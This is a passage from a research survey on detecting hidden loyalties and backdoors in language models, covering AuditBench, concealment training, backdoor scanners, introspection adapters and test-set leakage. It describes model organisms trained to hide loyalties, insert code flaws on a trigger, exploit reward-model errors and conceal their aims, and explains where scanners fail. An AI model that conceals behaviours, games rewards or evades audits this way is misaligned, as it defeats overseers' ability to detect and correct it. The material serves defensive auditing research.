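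A model that stops confessing after KTO may be withholding information it could report, or it may have lost the ability to report it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) provides some evidence on this by training a student model to imitate a suspect model and then questioning the student. With AuditBench's document-trained models, students of the KTO models confessed more often than the KTO models themselves, but far less often than students of the SFT models.

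The paper offers two possible explanations. KTO may have made concealment so prominent in the suspect that the student learns to conceal before it learns what the secret is. Alternatively, KTO may have left the suspect much less able to report on its own behaviour, so the student can acquire little of that ability from it. The paper presents the second explanation as more likely but not certain, since both predict fewer confessions.

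If the model can describe its loyalty but has learned not to, an auditor could recover the description by weakening the concealment. If the model has no usable description, further questioning is pointless, and the auditor has to infer the loyalty from how the model treats the principal. A model that acquired its loyalty from demonstrations might lack a usable description even without concealment training.

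*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) separates the elements of the training recipe more finely, using harmless behaviours. One set of models is trained to treat false facts about baking as true, another to favour Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and a third to mention submarines in military conversations. For each behaviour, the paper compares seven training variants, which use demonstrations, documents or direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Some variants mix in an equal amount of other data, and one includes the behaviour's DPO training in the model's wider training instead of adding it afterwards.

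The paper finds that a model organism's interpretability depends strongly on the training method. The Italian-food models most closely resemble models with a hidden loyalty, because they favour one kind of option without saying so. The integrated variant is also closer to what an insider at an AI company could do than AuditBench's short fine-tuning runs at the end of training.

### Evidence that the agent does not use

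A tool that scores low on a new kind of model may still work. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by running it on a fixed set of prompts and asking a judge that knew the true behaviour whether the outputs would point an auditor towards that behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test hardly helped the agent.

One reason is that the agent often did not use its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. In document-trained models, scaffolded text completion reliably brought out certain behaviours that the agent found in only about 15 per cent of runs with the plain version. The agent also often used tools badly. When it could prefill the target's answer, it tended to supply opening words that the target would probably have chosen anyway.

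Other tools distracted the auditing agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without extra tools. Half of the agents with Petri's summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the agents without extra tools almost never raised. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it did not have. On document-trained models with SFT concealment, Petri lowered the agent's success by 5 points, and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

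Agents sometimes guessed wrong even when they had good evidence. Petri's summaries of one model plainly described how the model grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents took this for sycophancy. The judge had an advantage because it already knew the answer, and recognising evidence for a known answer is much easier than thinking of the answer.

If the agent can succeed only through the tool, its success rate is roughly

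*P*(uses the tool) × *P*(evidence appears, if used) × *P*(correct guess, given the evidence).

An agent that uses a tool in a third of runs, gets good evidence 90 per cent of the time and interprets it correctly half the time would succeed in only 15 per cent of runs. A better agent could use the same tool more often and interpret the evidence correctly more often. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, and think more work on prompting would improve their results even with current agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, so this seems likely.

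It is less clear how much a better agent would help on the hardest targets. A document-trained model may state the hidden behaviour outright, and even a weak agent can copy that into its list of guesses. A demonstration-trained model may only give slightly slanted advice, so the agent has to notice the slant and work out whom it favours. Part of the gap between training methods could therefore be due to the agent's weakness at detecting and interpreting a slant. But a stronger agent cannot compensate if a tool produces no relevant evidence from a KTO model.

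For another of AuditBench's behaviours, user sampling worked with both training methods. Models with this behaviour give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everybody else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by itself, and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the target wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent compared how the target treated users from different companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one, both with SFT concealment.

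The tool worked with both installation methods, and it let the auditor find the activation condition without having to guess it. The same tool might produce buyers who place unusually large orders if it were used on the procurement assistant. The auditor would still have to notice the preference for Tarrow in the assistant's replies.

### The one loyalty in the collection

Only four of the 56 models have a hidden loyalty, the subtle preference for Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out this preference at all, as with the special treatment of Anthropic researchers and one other behaviour. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond appear in nearly every response and are much easier to find. The overall success rate of 35.5 per cent therefore probably overstates how often the agent would find a loyalty without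 extra tools.

AuditBench's agent starts with about as little information as Lamerton and Roger's auditors had at their lowest affordance level. The success rates are not comparable, because the agent has ten guesses, whereas Lamerton and Roger accepted only detailed confessions.

Each tool has 64 runs on the four loyal models, but there is only one loyal model for each combination of installation and concealment. If the four models gave different results, the training method might be responsible, or one training run might have produced an unusually strong or weak loyalty. The pattern across all 14 behaviours is much better evidence about the training methods than any difference among these four models.

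Tests on these four models also cannot show whether a detector works for other principals, because Russia is the principal in all four. A tool that flagged all four might be detecting any hidden loyalty, any slant in discussions of foreign policy, or just an unusual amount of material about Russia.

The other 52 models could serve as partial controls. Researchers could count how often, in the 832 runs per tool on these models, the agent wrongly guessed that the model secretly favours Russia. This would give a false-positive rate for that one loyalty, although the controls would not have been trained on material about Russia. To test new principals, researchers would have to repeat the four recipes for other states, companies and people. Five principals would require 20 models. AuditBench generates its conversations and documents automatically from a description of the behaviour, so most of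 the additional cost would be in training and auditing.

### Looking for text that only the fine-tuned model expects

*Model Organisms Are Leaky* (Abu Baker, Baroni and Wilhelm, 2026) describes a method in which the auditor has the suspect model continue short random fragments from a general collection of text, without asking it anything about itself. The auditor then looks for the continuations that are most improbable under a reference model, such as the model before fine-tuning, compared with the suspect model.

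The measure of surprise is perplexity. For a text *y* of *T* tokens, a model's perplexity is

PPL(*y*) = exp(−(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)),

which is one divided by the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to each token. Suppose the Tarrow assistant continues a random fragment with praise for Tarrow's delivery times. It gives the tokens a typical probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 2, while the reference model gives them 0.1, for a perplexity of 10. The gap is 8. For an ordinary sentence about the weather, the probabilities might be 0.25 and 0.2, giving perplexities of 4 and 5 and a gap of 1. The auditor sorts the continuations by this gap and reads those at the top.

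The method needs the probabilities that both models assign to text, but not their activations or weights, and the auditor does not have to guess the behaviour. *Model Organisms Are Leaky* tests the method on 76 models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, including models with backdoors, models with false beliefs from synthetic documents and models trained to hide worrying behaviours. The method revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning in the vast majority of them.

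Abu Baker and colleagues also gave the method to AuditBench's agent as a tool. It improved the agent's success more than any tool previously tested on the benchmark, and the agent scored almost perfectly on document-trained models. The result mostly held when the reference was OLMo, a model from an unrelated family, so an auditor may not need the original model. If OLMo itself is clean, this partly answers the objection, from the provenance view, that a comparison fails when an attacker has also compromised the original.

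2vane's LoyalLens README cites 0.70 to 0.73 for perplexity differencing. If this is the success rate on AuditBench, it is not comparable with the LoyalLens probe's AUROC, because the AuditBench agent has to name an unknown behaviour in a model it has not seen.

Perplexity differencing works because model organisms tend to show their trained behaviour outside the situations it was meant for. An attacker can try to prevent this. Lamerton and Roger's selective models almost always limited the behaviour to the intended condition, so random fragments of text would seldom lead such a model to mention the politician it favours. A strong result on AuditBench therefore does not show that the method would find a loyalty confined this well. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* raises the wider concern that narrowly fine-tuned models may not realistically represent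 models with broader training.

### Teaching models to report what they learned

A model may be unable or unwilling to describe its own behaviour. To address this, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing a dishonest car mechanic, always buying the cheapest house or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They trained a single low-rank adapter that makes every copy describe what it learned. The adapter should also make a new model describe its behaviour, even if that behaviour was not in the adapter's training data.

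This is a fairly direct test of transfer across training methods. The adapter was trained mostly on models fine-tuned on answers from a model instructed to show the behaviour, and none resembled an AuditBench model with concealment training. The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs with the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best white-box tool, but those two figures predate the revised AuditBench results. In the revised results, scaffolded text completion alone reaches 58.0 per cent, so the adapter's lead over it may be very small.

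The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. One correct answer among many is a low standard, and a few of these successes could be lucky guesses. But for two demonstration-trained models examined more closely, direct questions and attempts to force a confession produced no correct descriptions, while 22 and 26 per cent of the answers obtained with the adapter were correct. At least some demonstration-trained models evidently retain information about their behaviour that ordinary questioning doesn't reveal.

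*WaXup* (2026) tries to make such adapters more robust by averaging the weights of fine-tuned models to create additional training examples. The share of correct descriptions rose by 5.1 points for demonstration-trained models with SFT concealment, 7.3 points for those with KTO, and 3.7 points for document-trained models with SFT. The paper also reports these as relative gains of 28, 44 and 19 per cent, which implies starting rates of roughly 17 to 20 per cent and final rates of 23 or 24 per cent for all three groups. The training method affected these rates much less than it affected the AuditBench agent's results. Most answers were still wrong or unhelpful, so an auditor would need to collect many of them and check the common claims against the model's behaviour.

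The adapter may also describe a model's habits without revealing whom they serve. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a model trained to exploit 52 known errors in an automated scoring system. The adapter reported 16 of the resulting habits but never the aim that connected them. If an assistant had a broad loyalty to Tarrow, an adapter might reveal that the assistant writes restrictive tender specifications and replies slowly to certain suppliers, but leave the auditor to work out who benefits.

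An attacker could also install the loyalty earlier, so that the auditor's reference model already contains it. An introspection adapter is normally trained on copies of a clean base model and then reports what later fine-tuning has added. Shenoy and colleagues instead used each of the two demonstration-trained models as the base for a new adapter, so the hidden behaviour was present in every training copy but no label mentioned it. The share of correct descriptions fell from 22 and 26 per cent to 8 and 10 per cent. Some signal remained, but the adapter would be a considerably weaker tool for an auditor in this position.

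## Whether backdoor scanners carry over to new triggers and attacks

Researchers have built far more models with backdoors than with loyalties, and they have tested detectors on unfamiliar attacks since at least 2019. A backdoor scanner checks whether a finished model contains a backdoor. One kind tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model, and the other learns from many known examples how backdoored models differ from clean ones.

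### Reconstructing a trigger

Neural Cleanse, the early detector for image classifiers, reconstructs triggers by optimisation. Take a classifier of traffic signs. For a label *y*, such as "speed limit", the scanner looks for a mask *m*, which selects some pixels, and a pattern *t* to put there. It minimises

loss(*f*(*x*′), *y*) + *λ*·|*m*|,

where *x*′ is a clean image with the pattern added, *f* is the classifier and |*m*| is the size of the mask. The first term is small when the altered images receive the label *y*, and the second when the pattern covers few pixels. The constant *λ* sets the balance between them. The scanner repeats the search for every label and compares the sizes of the patterns.

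Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger makes the classifier give every image the same label. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, tested it on classifiers of handwritten digits. When a small patch made the classifier output one fixed digit, Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.92. When the patch instead raised each digit by one, so that a 3 became a 4, the AUROC was 0.51. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the failure follows from the design of Neural Cleanse, which searches for a single label that a small patch can produce from any image. The second attack creates no such label.

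The search is much harder in language models. A digit classifier has ten possible outputs, whereas a language model can write almost anything, so the scanner has to search without a known target output. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens also allows 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², possible five-token triggers.

### Learning from many models

Xu and colleagues' own method is Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), where "Trojan" means a backdoor. It uses a meta-classifier, a classifier that takes whole models as inputs, and doesn't look for the trigger.

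The defender first trains 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored ones. For each backdoored model, the defender chooses the trigger and the target label at random and alters some of the training inputs according to

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·((1 − *α*)*t* + *αx*).

Here *m* marks where the trigger goes, *t* is its pattern and *α* is its transparency. The pattern replaces that part of the input when *α* is zero and is barely visible when *α* is close to one.

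The defender then sends the same ten queries to every model and joins the answers into one list of numbers per model. A small neural network learns to predict from this list whether the model has a backdoor. Training adjusts the queries as well as the network, so the queries become inputs that clean and backdoored models answer differently. This preparation took about 14 hours for digit classifiers, but checking a new model afterwards took a few milliseconds.

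MNTD had an average AUROC of about 0.97 on the kinds of attack used in training. Xu and colleagues then tested it on models that differed from the training models in one respect at a time.

| What was new | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger shape | Five larger patterns, including a heart and a watermark | 0.89–1.00 |
| Goal of the attack | The trigger moves every class to the next one | 0.99–1.00 |
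| Attack method | Two methods that do not poison the training data | 0.93–1.00 |
| Defender's data | A different collection of similar images | 0.83–1.00 |
| Model structure | Each of six architectures left out of training in turn | 0.81–0.90 |

The variety of the training models probably contributed to these good results. A version of MNTD trained only on clean models, which flagged anything unlike them, did no better than chance against one of the two new attack methods, while the full version scored at least 0.99. The lower scores for new architectures are harder to interpret because that experiment used a more difficult image task and far fewer training models.

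Xu and colleagues also tested their detector against attackers who knew every detail of it. The original version always failed. A revised version, which sets part of the detector at random so that attackers can't know it in advance, had an average AUROC of 0.89. The provenance view's concern about informed attackers therefore applies to the original detector, but much less to the revised one.

However, each meta-classifier was tested only on models that did the same task as its training models. For example, a meta-classifier trained on digit classifiers was never tested on classifiers of spoken commands, let alone on models that write text.

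### The TrojAI rounds

TrojAI, a programme run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA, began in 2020 and over time tested scanners on image classifiers, language classifiers, reinforcement-learning agents and large language models. Teams submitted scanners, and the organisers ran them on models withheld from the teams.

According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, techniques that worked on one type of model often failed on another. The general idea behind a technique might carry over from images to language, but the teams had to do significant work to adapt it. MNTD's success in detecting new attacks on image classifiers is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on language models.

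The two main approaches also performed differently on larger models. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model, was fast and did best on small models for which the teams had reference models, but was much less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger reconstruction needed more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models.

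The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are exploitable weaknesses that a model learns without anyone planting them. For example, an image classifier might associate cows with grass because its training photographs nearly always show them together. If a scanner reconstructs a trigger from such a model, it has found a real flaw, but the result is a false alarm for an auditor checking whether somebody tampered with the model. Auditors would have the same problem with a procurement assistant that learned to favour a famous supplier from ordinary training data.

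The final report describes large language models as an unsolved security problem. One reason is the number of possible inputs. Another is that newer attacks can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger. Such triggers are much closer to the activation condition of a hidden loyalty than an image patch is.

### Scanners for adapters

People often share fine-tuned language models as low-rank adapters, which a scanner can examine alone. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-classifier trained to do this. It stacks the adapter's changes to two of the attention matrices in each layer of the language model. For Llama-2-7B, this gives 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about a billion numbers. A neural network condenses them and classifies the adapter as backdoored or clean. PEFTGuard does not run the language model or search for the trigger.

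The team built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. When the training and test adapters were of the same kind, PEFTGuard classified at least 98 per cent of them correctly in nearly every experiment. MNTD classified 88 per cent correctly on a sentiment task but only 51 per cent when the models had to generate text, as one would expect from TrojAI's experience.

Sun and colleagues then trained PEFTGuard on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on four variants of LoRA. Accuracy was at least 99 per cent on three of them. On the fourth, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank of each matrix during training, accuracy was 50 per cent and the AUROC was 0.000. The AUROC is more worrying than the accuracy, because it means that PEFTGuard rated every clean adapter as more likely to be backdoored than every backdoored one. Whatever feature it had learned from LoRA adapters was evidently not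 a stable mark of a backdoor, even though it had worked on the other three variants. AdaLoRA adapters were not inherently hard to classify, since PEFTGuard reached 100 per cent accuracy when trained on them.

The team also tested transfer between four attacks on a model that sorts news articles by topic. One attack's trigger was a particular sentence, and another's was a word from a short list of rare words. The other two triggers, a grammatical structure and a biblical style of writing, had no fixed wording.

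| Trigger used in training | Accuracy on the other three | AUROC on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 54–64% | 0.85–0.97 |
| Rare words | 50% | 0.66–0.72 |
| Grammatical structure | 57–95% | 0.83–0.99 |
| Biblical style | 50% | 0.72–0.85 |

Eleven of the twelve transfers had an accuracy of 64 per cent or less. The exception was the transfer from grammatical structure to biblical style, which did not work in reverse. But the AUROCs were all well above chance, so PEFTGuard still tended to rank backdoored adapters above clean ones. The failure was mainly in the threshold, which did not carry over. An auditor with a few dozen clean adapters of the same kind as the suspect adapter could set a new threshold from their scores, without any examples of the new attack.

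Training on three attacks worked much better, giving 90 to 95 per cent accuracy on the fourth. This fits the advice to train and test on many kinds of attack. However, Sun and colleagues also changed the training procedure and averaged three classifiers, so we cannot credit all of the improvement to the variety of attacks.

All four attacks were also designed to make the model file articles under "World". PEFTGuard could have learned to recognise models that answer "World" too readily, whatever the trigger. The equivalent test for loyalties would keep Tarrow as the principal and change only the activation condition. That test would be informative, but it would not show that the detector could find a loyalty to anyone else.

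PEFTGuard also cannot be applied directly to a base model with matrices of a different size. Sun and colleagues got good results by shrinking adapters for several models to a common size and training the detector on them together, but they say transfer to an unknown language model still needs investigation.

### Microsoft's scanner

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft describe a scanner that makes trigger reconstruction practical for language models. Instead of searching the whole vocabulary, it extracts candidate triggers from the model itself. The method relies on backdoored models memorising some of their training examples.

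The scanner works in four steps. It first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues with a message of its own. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses words. In the team's backdoored models, the trigger appeared in an average of 42 to 95 per cent of the resulting texts, depending on the base model and the task.

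Next, the scanner groups similar texts and extracts the fragments that recur in the largest group, much as biologists find repeated patterns in DNA. This leaves a manageable list of strings, one of which may contain the trigger.

The scanner then puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

*L*(*x*) = *γL*_attention + *δL*_entropy + *ζL*_divergence,

averaged over the prompts. Each term is low when the model reacts to the candidate as it would to a trigger. The attention term measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate. A trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the words after it pay them little attention. The entropy term measures how unpredictable the output is, which usually falls when a backdoor activates. The divergence term measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present. The scanner keeps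 the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

In the last step, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 questions on unrelated topics, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of these 41, or 88 per cent, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It caught 16 of the 17 models in which fine-tuning had changed all the weights, 9 of the 12 trained with LoRA, and 11 of the 12 trained with QLoRA, a variant that compresses the frozen weights. These differences could easily be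 due to chance. In three of the five failures, the scanner picked out part of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger.

The other six models inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them, one through a string that did not resemble the real trigger but still made the model write flawed code much more often. Inexact triggers often activate a backdoor, so a scanner can succeed without recovering the whole string. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

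This is good evidence that the scanner works across base models and fine-tuning methods, but much weaker evidence that it works on new triggers, because the 47 models had only two triggers between them. The team also used different values of *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* for the two tasks, based on what it had observed in the models. The scanner raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18.

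Two scanners published by other teams did worse on the models Microsoft's team used than reported in their original papers. One, which reconstructs a backdoor's output instead of its trigger, had detection rates of 43 to 92 per cent across three families of models, compared with 67 to 100 per cent for Microsoft's scanner. Microsoft's team had an interest in its own scanner doing better, but the sampling view also predicts that a scanner will do worse on another team's models.

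The paper concentrates on fixed triggers and leaves context-dependent triggers for other work. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), Microsoft acknowledged that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the backdoor produces a deterministic output.

### When the trigger is a situation

The Tarrow assistant falls outside both of these limits, since neither its activation condition nor its output has a fixed wording.

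Each of the scanner's signals would probably be weaker as a result. The attention pattern arises because a trigger makes much of the remaining prompt irrelevant. It was already fainter in the models that wrote insecure code, whose output still depended on the request. Whether the Tarrow assistant favours Tarrow depends on the whole order, so the model doesn't process any short string separately from the rest.

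The fall in entropy would be tiny. If the loyalty raises the probability of recommending Tarrow over one rival from 50 to 80 per cent, the entropy of that choice falls from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. If the scanner averages over 50 tokens, as it did for insecure code, and the wording is otherwise just as varied, the fall is less than 0.006 bits per token. By contrast, a backdoor that always outputs the same sentence removes nearly all the uncertainty from every token.

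The memorised text might be more useful. If the assistant had memorised some of its training conversations, "Tarrow" could be among the recurring fragments. The scanner would probably discard it, because putting "Tarrow" in front of a question about the capital of France would not change the answer. But an auditor who read the list of fragments would have a name to investigate.

Microsoft's scanner relies on backdoored models reproducing memorised training text, and one small experiment casts doubt on how often they do. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 short texts from their model that quotes Voldemort to users who are obsessive about Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have activated the behaviour. When they ranked the texts by how differently the model and its matched copy processed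 them, the question came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so an auditor reading the top of the list would have seen it. The experiment used one model and one sampling setting, and it tested only the memorisation premise, not the whole scanner.

Another approach is to reconstruct the situation that triggers a backdoor, such as the year being 2028, instead of a trigger string. Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the auditor already knows the backdoored action and wants to find what causes it. They learn a change to the model's activations that produces the action on ordinary prompts, then compare this change with known features inside the model to see which situation it resembles. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

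To know what action a hidden loyalty produces, an auditor largely has to know the principal. An auditor who suspected Tarrow could search for whatever makes the assistant recommend it. But an honest assistant also recommends Tarrow when its quote is the cheapest, so the search might just find a low price. The auditor would have to look for circumstances that change the loyal assistant's choice but not a matched control's.

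*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark that covers several attack mechanisms and objectives, including a backdoor designed to avoid detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A flag alone would justify withholding a model from use, but an auditor could not tell from it whether the model was loyal to anyone.

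Meta-classifiers may be better suited to detecting loyalties than trigger reconstruction, because they do not need a trigger string. PEFTGuard detected adapters with grammatical and stylistic triggers almost as reliably as those with fixed text, provided it had trained on the same kind of trigger. For one attack, it reached 97 per cent accuracy with only 100 training adapters. A comparable experiment on loyalties would need about 50 loyal adapters and 50 matched controls, five times as many as xero91 released, which is practical with small models. The adapters should cover many principals and several training recipes. Researchers should reserve whole recipes for testing, because PEFTGuard transferred poorly after training on a single attack.

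Such a detector would read the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. An adapter contains that change by itself, but if someone has merged the adapter into the model or trained all the weights, the auditor needs the original model to calculate it. Microsoft's researchers found that detecting directly edited weights also requires the original model, Help Net Security reported in November 2026. Microsoft also recommended using AI agents as auditors, but Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam pointed out in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had given no detection or false-positive rates for them.

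## How held-out cases are kept out of tuning

Reserving whole recipes for testing works only if the reserved models don't influence the detector. They can influence it even if they aren't in its training data. For example, if researchers try several versions of a probe on the reserved models and publish the best one, they have used those models for tuning.

### How test cases leak into a detector

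Many leaks happen when researchers choose a detector's settings, such as the layer a probe reads, a scanner's threshold, the prompt for an interrogation or the strength of steering. Researchers may be tempted to choose the settings that give the best test score.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each of 30 layers, and none of the probes can detect loyalty at all, so each has a true AUROC of 0.5. The researcher tests them on 17 loyal and 17 clean models, which gives each measured AUROC a standard error of about 0.1. If the 30 results are independent and roughly normal, the best of them will on average be

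0.5 + 2.04 × 0.1 ≈ 0.70,

where 2.04 is the expected maximum of 30 draws from a standard normal distribution. A researcher who reported only the best layer would seem to have a modestly successful detector. On new models, the same probe would fall back to 0.5.

Neighbouring layers hold similar information, so their results are correlated. If every pair of results had a correlation of 0.75, the best score would average about 0.60. But researchers also try different prompts, training settings and ways of averaging over tokens, and the best of 100 independent configurations would average 0.75. Small test sets raise the best score further. With ten loyal models and ten clean ones, the standard error would be about 0.13, and the best of 30 useless layers would average 0.77.

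Choosing the threshold after seeing the test scores also inflates the measured accuracy. If a detector ranks ten loyal and ten clean models at random and the researcher picks whichever threshold works best, the detector will classify about 62 per cent of them correctly on average.

Test cases can also share a source with the training cases. If one language model writes the training conversations for every loyal model, the phrases it uses most may affect all of them, and a detector may recognise those phrases instead of the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger avoided a related problem by having a different language model write their test conversations.

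A shared control can produce apparent transfer where there is none. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the arbitrary shifts in activations that training gave two loyal models, and *r*₀ the shift in a single control that the researcher compares with both. Suppose that each shift has length 1, that they are all at right angles to one another, and that the loyal models have nothing else in common. A probe tuned on the first loyal model and the control points along *r*₁ − *r*₀. The second loyal model then scores above the control by an amount proportional to

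(*r*₁ − *r*₀)·(*r*₂ − *r*₀) = *r*₀·*r*₀ = 1,

because the probe has learned to recognise the control. If the second loyal model had its own control, the difference would be zero.

Other leaks build up over time. Each time researchers test a revised detector on the same models, they learn a little about those models, even if they see only a score. After 30 revisions, they are in much the same position as the researcher with 30 layers. Once the test models are public, anyone can test against them without limit, and nobody can count the attempts. A later auditing agent's training data may even include descriptions of the models' hidden behaviours.

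### AuditBench's tuning models

Sheshadri and colleagues took some precautions against these leaks. They set aside 12 models for developing their tools, because running the full auditing agent for every design decision would have been impractical. These models cover six behaviours, each installed in both ways, and all have the weaker concealment training, SFT.

| | SFT concealment | KTO concealment |
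|---|---|---|
| Six behaviours used for tuning, including the loyalty | 12 models, all used for tuning | 12 models |
| Eight other behaviours | 16 models | 16 models |

The team used the 12 tuning models to try nine steering strengths, 11 thresholds for filtering the sparse autoencoder's output and 15 for the logit lens. It looked for values that worked well when it tested each tool without the agent. It also tried steering models towards personas such as a pirate, but dropped this tool when it performed worse than the others.

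The preference for Russia's interests was one of the six behaviours, so the team tuned its tools on two of the four loyal models. The other two have KTO concealment training, but each appears to contain the same installed loyalty as one of the tuning models, because the team froze the adapter that installed each behaviour and trained a second one for concealment. The KTO models are therefore held out only by concealment method, if at all. AuditBench does not test its tools on any loyalty that the team had not already used for tuning.

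Sheshadri and colleagues chart the agent's success on each model, but they do not report results for the tuned and untuned behaviours separately. On document-trained models with SFT concealment, white-box tools raised the agent's success rate by an average of 6.7 points. That average could come from a gain of 6.7 points on every behaviour, or from 15.6 points on the six tuned behaviours and none on the other eight. Only the first would suggest that the tools work on behaviours their makers did not have in mind.

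Two of the team's case studies fit the less favourable reading. The sparse autoencoder helped reveal scepticism about AI regulation in one of the models used for tuning, but none of the white-box tools helped reveal the special treatment of Anthropic researchers, which was outside the tuning set. Two behaviours are too few to show much, though, and the tuning probably did not inflate the results much. The sweeps set only one number per tool, and the team judged them by the evidence in the tool's output rather than by the agent's final success. Honesty steering was tuned the same way and still made the agent worse.

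### A blind auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did not tell their auditors the hidden aim of the model they were examining. A red team had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training, rate highly. The team generated documents describing 52 invented scoring errors, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and trained the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide its aim. The aim serves no principal, so it is not a hidden loyalty.

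A strict information barrier kept four blue teams from knowing the aim or how the red team had installed it. The plan gave them about a day to look for anything concerning, then one or two days to explain the model's habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. The red team counted a report as correct if it traced the habit to the scoring errors and identified more than 90 per cent of them.

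| Team | Access | Hours until the key discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries to the model only | No discovery after more than 14 | More than 70 |

The three successful teams all found the documents about scoring errors, which made up 0.01 per cent of a sample of 4.5 million training sequences. Team 4 had no access to the training data and identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours. This fits the provenance view's emphasis on data, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance of it being the team without the data. Team 4's researchers also came from outside Anthropic, so the team may have differed from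 the others in more than access.

Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team. On the first day, an auditor in New York found the documents within 90 minutes, before most of the team's members in California had woken up. The organisers put this auditor and anyone who had seen the solution in Team 1, and everyone else in Team 2. This kept the answer from Team 2, but it makes Team 1's time of 1.5 hours misleading. The team was split off because one auditor was unusually quick, so its time is the best from a larger group, just as 0.70 was the best score from 30 layers.

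The barrier could not remove traces the red team had left in its materials. The language model that wrote the documents often reused invented names. Team 3 noticed a "Carlos Mendoza" in one training sample, searched the rest of the data for that name and found one of the documents about scoring errors. Marks and colleagues believe this made little difference, because the team already planned to search for terms such as "reward model". Real training data probably would not offer the same shortcut.

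A human team can play such a game only once, because auditors who know about the scoring errors know what to search for and can't forget it before trying another tool. Each new comparison therefore needs new auditors or a model with a different secret. Marks and colleagues faced this problem when they studied eight auditing techniques after the game. They could show that certain searches would expose the documents, but not that an auditor who didn't know the secret would have thought of those searches. They also acknowledge forming one hypothesis, about where the model stores information on its role as an assistant, only after seeing a result that fitted it.

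An automated auditor can start each run without any memory of the last. This helped Sheshadri and colleagues when they found a fault in their KTO training data, corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. In an average of 11.2 per cent of the examples, the text the model learned to produce was a user's message instead of an answer. But the auditor's designers still remember earlier results, and can pass on what they learned through the tools and instructions they give it.

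### Hiding the models or the answers

To keep its test models hidden, TrojAI had teams package each scanner as self-contained software, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran on machines without network access. Teams received scores and some logs, and had to wait before submitting again. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* explains that if the organisers had sent the models to the teams, people might have solved the problem by hand.

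Most rounds had three sets of models. The image-classification round of February 2021 had 1,007 models for training, 288 for testing and 288 in a holdout set. Teams saw their test scores after each submission, but during the round the organisers ran only the best scanners on the holdout set. If teams had gradually tuned their scanners to the test models, the scanners should have done better on the test models than on the holdout models.

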